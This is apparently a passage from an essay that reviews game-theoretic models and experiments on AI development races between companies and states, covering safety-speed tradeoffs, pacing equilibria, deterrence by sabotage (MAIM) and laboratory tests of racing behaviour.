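If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it can afford only as much care as its lead allows. Call its lead over the second team *Δ*. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind only if that is at least as good, so the most safety the leader can choose is

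*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the enmity is half as great, a leader with the same lead chooses twice as much safety, and the risk falls to 40 percent. Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because it shrinks the lead. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

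In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take care and weak ones gamble. The formulas imply these chances of disaster, in percent:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
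| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

The danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. When skill matters a lot (the last row) and teams know only their own capability, the winner is usually a strong team, and strong teams take full precautions. If capabilities are public, two strong teams can find that they are nearly level and cut safety to beat each other. Adding teams generally raises the danger, but it lowers the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took care.

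### Why racing companies go so fast

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds time to the problem. The model follows identical companies through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a speed of

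d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*).

Here *K* is computing power, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *φ* is the productivity of that research, which grows tenfold over the period because AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22, partly because the company's computing power keeps growing.

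Safety research meanwhile builds up knowledge, *S*. The hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per month if it has not happened yet, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The *h* term is the danger of having a system of a given capability. The *k* term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet understands. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

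Slowing down therefore lets researchers learn more before each dangerous stage, but the world also spends more months at each stage. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, defined as how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. If safety research produced no new knowledge, *V* would be negative and no company would have a reason to slow down.

The companies also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by e^*κ*. With *κ* = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies those odds by about 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of both of its two rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level. The prize makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, and the companies split the rest equally. A catastrophe that starts at any company wipes out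 the industry's total value.

Now suppose that one of *N* companies considers arriving a month sooner. It gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its money earlier. It also gains *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from better odds of the prize, all of which it takes from its rivals. If every company hurried by a month, the cumulative hazard would rise by *V*, but this company runs only one of the *N* projects, so hurrying alone adds *V*/*N*. It stops speeding up when cost and gain are equal, at *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the racing condition:

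*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule set the same research share for every company, slowing down would reduce the danger at every project without changing any company's chance of winning the prize. The best common rule for the companies therefore stops at *V* = *r*.

With three companies, *r* = 0.25 percent a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent. A racing company will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, whereas a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough under a common rule.

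| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
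| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation. He then assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and chose *κ* to make this an equilibrium. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results.

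The results also depend on the assumed growth in computing power. A research share of 0.06 percent is not necessarily a halt, because computing power that kept doubling every six months for 69 months would end up almost 3,000 times as large. The assumed danger matters even more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. The calibration fails if the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes, although the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff as the model does. At those levels, the companies would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed didn't improve their chances of winning the prize.

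### The prize and the shared danger

Two forces make catastrophe more likely when companies race than when they follow a common rule. Speed improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and much of the danger it creates falls on others (the hazard externality). It is hard to say how much each force contributes, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead first has to count in full the danger that its own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

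The answers differ because the effects of the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives any private gain, including a better chance of the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. Its share falls to 44 percent in the version with a 25 percent danger, so Gan can call the prize the main cause of racing only if the danger is high.

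Complete openness would remove both forces. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the projects, and their dangers, together. Each company would then want the same pace as under the common rule. In this model, perfect copying removes the reason to race as well as the lead that defenders of racing worry about losing in premise 4. Real releases are much less open, because companies keep some research private and delays between discovery and publication give the discoverer a head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too.

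If one of the three companies cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan also applies the model to safety audits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would lose 26 to 34 percent of the benefit by racing faster.

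The model probably exaggerates this response. A company that spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety and 75 percent on research has none left for customers, but the model doesn't penalize this because the company's payoff excludes revenue from services. The model also leaves out what an auditor might do directly, such as finding a fault before a company trains its next system. Even on Gan's figures, a fall of 21 points would be worthwhile. But his argument shows that a company with more safety research can still gain by going faster, so rules about safety are a poor substitute for rules about speed.

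### When companies can watch and respond

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at speed 1 or pace, which means advancing together along the threshold at speed *g*.

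Each company's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Take the simplest case, in which the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. A company that slows from 1 to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)*β* back, so slowing together costs each company (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Comparing these costs with the hazard gives three regions:

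- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the danger doesn't justify even a joint slowdown. Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would rather pace, but neither wants to slow down if the other will race regardless.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A company that is ahead would rather slow to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows.

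With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing becomes easier because a company gives up less growth by staying at the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it is under the rising hazard. The region between the cutoffs has the same structure as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between states.

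In the pacing equilibrium, a leader slightly above the threshold pauses, sometimes after a short further race, and lets both safety and its rival catch up. A leader far above the threshold races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the systems it had already built would stay dangerous during the pause.

All this assumes that the companies can see each other's capabilities, including those of unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A company that is supposed to be pacing can then race undetected for a time *L*. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the cheating company has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can't close because neither company can go faster than 1.

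In the middle region, provided that the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than some limit. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the limit is about 0.6 units of time, though the unit is arbitrary and can't be read as months. The result gives companies that want to pace a reason to let an outside evaluator such as METR watch their internal models, because that shortens the lag. Hidden models matter less outside the middle region, because pacing fails whatever the lag when the danger is low enough, and can survive any lag when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*.

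Learning sooner that a rival has stopped development doesn't always help prevent disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop developing AI but can never start again. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would add more to the risk of disaster than to profit. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The result also depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

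In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, information about rivals often makes the race more dangerous because teams choose their safety levels only once. A team that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to cut safety further. When companies can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them make their restraint conditional on their rival's. Frontier developers release new AI systems every few months and study each other's, so formal models with repeated choices are a better guide to the effects of transparency.

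### Do more competitors make it worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the chance of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how a company leader can sincerely warn about the danger and still keep building.

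Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe also changes at the critical number. When the number of companies is below it, more resources can make catastrophe less likely, because each company can invest more in safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in reducing the number of competitors, and in a cautious public project.

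A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it more competitive. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown limit. A single developer is the most careful, two competitors are the most dangerous case, and each additional competitor makes the race safer, as long as no company values the prize for winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

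For example, if the prize is worth a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe, and small advantages are nearly decisive, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. The risk falls because a company that loosens its restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins when it has many competitors. Its loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, since it would be ruined just as completely however many competitors it had.

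Gan finds that companies race harder when there are more of them (see the table above). His result differs from Polborn's because the two models assign the danger differently. In Gan's main version, each company accounts for a smaller part of the industry's danger as the number of companies grows, so it has less reason to hold back. In Polborn's model, the company that goes furthest raises the danger by the full amount, however many rivals it has. Gan also tries a version in which each project carries a fixed danger of its own. With the prize he chose, the pressure on each company peaks when there are three companies, but the total danger still rises with every company added, up to the five he tested.

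So a regulator deciding whether to allow a merger between AI developers would need to know whether danger comes mainly from the most reckless developer or adds up across all of them. Going from two companies to one looks safer in both models. But neither model includes the political danger of leaving one company in control, which premise 5 is about.

The models also differ on whether one company's restraint leads its rivals to slow down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, rivals in the 2026 model do so if the company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what the companies are otherwise worth, and by speeding up if it is small. In Polborn's, a company that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without reducing the risk, which depends on the least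 restrained company.

None of this applies to ordinary product faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build services on one provider's language model and pay for accidents such as bad advice. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that spending. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where a company's own precautions can't protect it from a careless rival.

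### What a lead can buy

The clearest support for premise 3 is the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader uses its lead to be safer. But its safety level is only *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so most of the danger remains when the lead is small and the enmity is high. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, which is hard if its rivals hide their best models.

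Even a large lead may not help if the followers can cause a disaster themselves. In *Racing to the precipice* they can't, because only the winner's system is dangerous. In Gan's model every company's project is dangerous, which is the main reason one company's restraint still leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that stays at the safety threshold protects everyone until its rival catches up. After that, safety depends on whether the rival also stops at the threshold. A lead therefore gives the leader time, which helps most if the leader uses it to secure the rival's restraint or to advance safety research that the rival will also apply.

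Gan's model starts the companies level, so it can't test premise 3 directly, but it does give a rough idea of how much a year's delay lowers the risk. In his scenario, a rule that delays every company by 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but a leader that used such a lead to delay alone would lower the risk by less than this if its rivals' projects were also dangerous.

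All the models of catastrophic risk assume that players pursue their own payoffs and agree on how the danger grows. A company that also counted the harm to the public would hold back more readily, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. But real developers disagree about the danger, and some think they would handle it better than their rivals, which gives even a worried company a reason to hurry. In Polborn's model, the company most eager to win sets the level of risk for everyone. If that company is the leader, it may prefer to go faster even when its lead gives it enough time to work on safety.

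## Theories of rivalry between states: fear, sabotage and mutual restraint

Theories of rivalry between states have to account for the risk of an attack as well as the risk of an accident. Like a company, a state that fears falling behind can hurry. It can also sabotage its rival's data centres or go to war, whereas a company can't lawfully stop its rival, and no court can enforce a truce between two states.

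One source of attacks is the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe. Suppose the US government moves a frontier developer's computers to a guarded military site to protect them from thieves. Officials in Beijing can't see inside, and a secret weapons project would need the same guards. If they respond by speeding up their own programme, Washington will conclude it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither government wants a war.

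In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis of the security dilemma, in which states that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. Governments could count each other's missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters. Companies also do most of the work on their own schedules, so rival states can mistake a commercial decision for a government's strategy.

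### How danger changes the game

An invented game shows how the chance of disaster affects the decision to race. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. If one races alone and succeeds, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race and avoid disaster, each gets 5. A disaster gives both of them −20, whoever caused it. The table shows each state's expected score at different probabilities of disaster.

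| Chance of disaster with one racer / with two | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% / 15% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 1.25 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% / 30% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% / 40% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −5 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

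At 10 and 15 percent, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, more than the 6 for mutual restraint. If the other state races, racing is worth 1.25 points and restraint is worth −2. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 1.25 points each, although both would prefer the 6 points from mutual restraint.

At 20 and 30 percent, racing alone is worth only 4, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, racing as well is less bad than holding back. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will hold back is above 3/7, or about 43 percent.

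Inspections can solve the stag hunt because each side mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back, so an agreement would also need a penalty of more than 1 point for racing alone. The two governments must also agree on the danger. If one believes the figures are 10 and 15 percent, it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes they are 20 and 30 percent will then race too.

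Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result in their study for RAND. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* summarises it, restraint becomes stable when the risk outweighs the first-mover advantage. In the example above, racing alone adds 4 points if it succeeds, while a disaster leaves the racer 30 points worse off, at −20 instead of 10. A 10 percent chance of disaster is therefore an expected loss of 3 points, which isn't enough to deter a lone racer, but a 20 percent chance is an expected loss of 6, which is.

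In Root's games, the United States and China can also sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the most economic growth in the first game, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate, as it does for the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accumulating dangers of AI itself are the only addition that favours cooperation.

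### Deploying at an expected loss

In the last row of the table, a state holds back even when its rival races, because joining the race would double the risk of disaster. If the risk were instead 30 percent with either one or both states racing, joining would be worth 3.5 points more than staying out, whether a disaster took away 20 points or 2,000.

David Tan builds *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on this observation. In his model, two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system works as intended and the first mover wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

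- First mover: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is larger than *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose the prize is 10, the cost is 1, a disaster means a loss of 20, and the system has an even chance of working. The first state to deploy can expect −6 and its rival −10. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will go first and accept the −6. Deploying first doesn't break even until the prize reaches 22, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will go first for any prize above 2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a disaster means a loss of 40 instead of 20, the region runs from 2 to 42.

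Tan compares an AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In his account, a more destructive nuclear war is a stronger deterrent because a state that refrains from a first strike survives, but a state that refrains from racing to AGI is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

A government has a stronger motive to race if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system a 50 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 40 percent. With the numbers above, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it would expect a payoff of −11 from its own system and −12 from its rival's. This motive grows with the size of the disaster. A frightening accident could therefore speed up the race if each government concludes that the other's system is the dangerous one.

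These results depend on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway, at once and at the same risk. If waiting instead gave the rival enough confidence to spend longer on safety, and its chance of success rose from 50 to 80 percent, the waiting state's expected payoff would rise from −10 to −4. Waiting would then be better than going first, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan replies that the RAND study describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way. Whether a race can still slow down at that point is an empirical question, and Tan's model assumes that it can't.

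In the race Tan describes, verification can reduce the pressure to rush early on but increase it near the end. While inspectors can confirm that the rival is years away from a usable system, the leader has no reason to rush and can decide on the merits. But if inspectors later report that one side is about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything.

Tan proposes sharing the prize to remedy this last sprint. In the example, the first mover would wait until deployment was good for the two states together only if the follower received about 48 percent of the value. Such a deal would be hard to enforce. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that any promise the United States made before gaining complete dominance could bind it afterwards. Prize-sharing is therefore easiest to arrange when the winner would still need something from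 the loser, which means the race is not winner-takes-all.

### The uncertain years before AGI

Kreps puts the greatest danger earlier than Tan does. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that miscalculation is most likely during a long "pre-AGI zone", when governments expect something transformative but can't judge how close their rivals are. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer, if governments and leading companies can follow one another's progress through published evaluations and estimates of computing power. AGI itself might then help prevent crises, for instance by showing leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade.

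Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume. He thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners and governments have too little time to adapt. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, whereas the balance in AI can change within weeks or months. He worries about a preemptive war and about a "flash war" in which automated military systems escalate before anyone can intervene.

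The two also disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would mainly reduce the time for safety work.

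Kreps's proposal depends on both speed and openness, but competition tends to encourage secrecy along with speed. It also depends on a recognisable end to the ambiguity. The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra counted as AGI suggests that there may be no such moment, and governments could still be guessing about each other's systems long after companies announce AGI. Her case for transparency is stronger, because transparency would reduce miscalculation at any speed, at least until the last stage that worries Tan.

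How frightened a government should be also depends on what the winner could do. James Fearon, another contributor, rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. To attack a nuclear power safely, a state would have to destroy all its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, or build a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far richer countries, and a rival's large lead in AI might not remove that protection.

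If Fearon is right, coming second is not the total defeat that Tan's model assumes, and the most alarming version of premise 1 is false. The leading state could still gain a great deal in a fight over territory such as Taiwan. Fearon also concedes that states would respond to any threat to their nuclear forces with new weapons and riskier procedures.

This argument reassures only governments that believe it, so Karl Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little influence over how AGI is described compared with companies, which attract investment by making large claims. He also thinks China might not want to attack American projects, because it could let the United States pay for the breakthrough, then copy it and put it to better use.

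### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on the fear that a rival's AI could prove decisive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from seeking that dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds rather than on the threat of revenge after an attack.

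In the two-by-two game, sabotage penalises a state that races while the other holds back. The other state would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A government could give way at any step.

The threat can keep the peace only if several conditions hold. Rivals must be able to see one another's projects, through spies at first and perhaps later through inspectors. They need a shared idea of what would trigger an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning AI research done without human researchers. Rivals must also be able to reach the targets, so states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Finally, each side must believe that the attacks will stop if it complies.

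Besides making a recommendation, Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Delaney breaks this prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China then delays American development by at least six months. He also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can think each step is likely and still doubt that all three will happen.

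The recommendation is to make such a standoff more orderly through talks about thresholds, graduated responses and inspections. A state could accept the prediction but prefer another way to manage the danger.

### Would the threat work?

Critics have focused on what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that fully automated research would be a very late warning. AI's share of research grows gradually, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge with much less information.

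Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because automated research inside a company could go unnoticed, and a rival might not know whether anyone had crossed the line. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious, so the only doubt is how Washington would respond.

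Inspections could help states judge when the threat of sabotage should apply, but MIRI says this reasoning is circular because states are supposed to win inspections by making that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on spying at first. They think states have little reason to accept inspections until the threat of sabotage makes refusing them worse.

Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run fails can restart from a saved copy, and an attack on many separate sites would probably miss some. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may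 as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Other states could then consider further steps. But if those steps include attacks on targets outside the AI programme, MAIM becomes a way to punish a country rather than block a project, and MIRI considers punishment far more likely to escalate.

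A delay might still be worthwhile if two states slowed each other's AI development without a war, since the effect could resemble a mutual slowdown. But it would reduce the danger only if developers used the extra time to work on safety, and teams busy repairing damage from sabotage may have less attention for that work.

The last major objection is that MAIM could cause the war it aims to prevent. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, to be especially tempted by war if it loses hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that doing without MAIM would bring calm, but it doesn't show that MAIM lowers the risk, because a government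 that prepares for sabotage and comes to regard it as legitimate may use it more readily.

### Protection and restraint

MAIM conflicts with the tight security that Aschenbrenner considers necessary to protect the American lead (premise 4). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work. Delaney follows this logic to the odd conclusion that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity.

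*Against racing to AGI* argues that partial protection could be the worst case. If projects became almost immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

Other strategists think protecting the AI industry would make war less likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks, much as nuclear powers built forces that could survive a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

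Which side is right depends on how decisive an advantage AI would give. Two rival states can both have nuclear forces that would survive an attack, so both can feel safe. The same is true of protected data centres if AI brings only a gradual advantage. But if a project in one of those data centres could soon disarm the other state, protecting it makes the threat worse. Resilience therefore suits the world Fearon describes, while MAIM is meant for the one Aschenbrenner describes. A government that doesn't know which world it is in can still get better at tracing covert attacks, which Mueller considers useful under any strategy.

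In the final chapter of the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose reducing the security dilemma through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, rather than a treaty covering all AI. The cartel would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The proposal assumes that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, because a state that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to reveal where its military AI was. The cartel would also do less to reassure a rival that feared the general-purpose model itself, since a developer could train one in a civilian data centre without any military marking.

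## Laboratory experiments on racing

Premise 2 holds that the rival will race whatever the other side does. Researchers can test a small version of this claim in a laboratory by paying people to compete and recording whether their choices depend on their rival's. Teesside University began a project to do this in 2023, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, because earlier work on safety in AI races was mostly theoretical. The project led to the experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

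### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The average race would therefore last nine rounds, and participants didn't know which round would be the last.

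Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever had gone furthest when the race ended and was split if players tied.

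The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in 6 of 9 rounds under the 60 percent cap had a 60 × 6/9 = 40 percent chance of a setback. The loser kept its earnings from the rounds and faced no such risk.

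The table gives a player's expected points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

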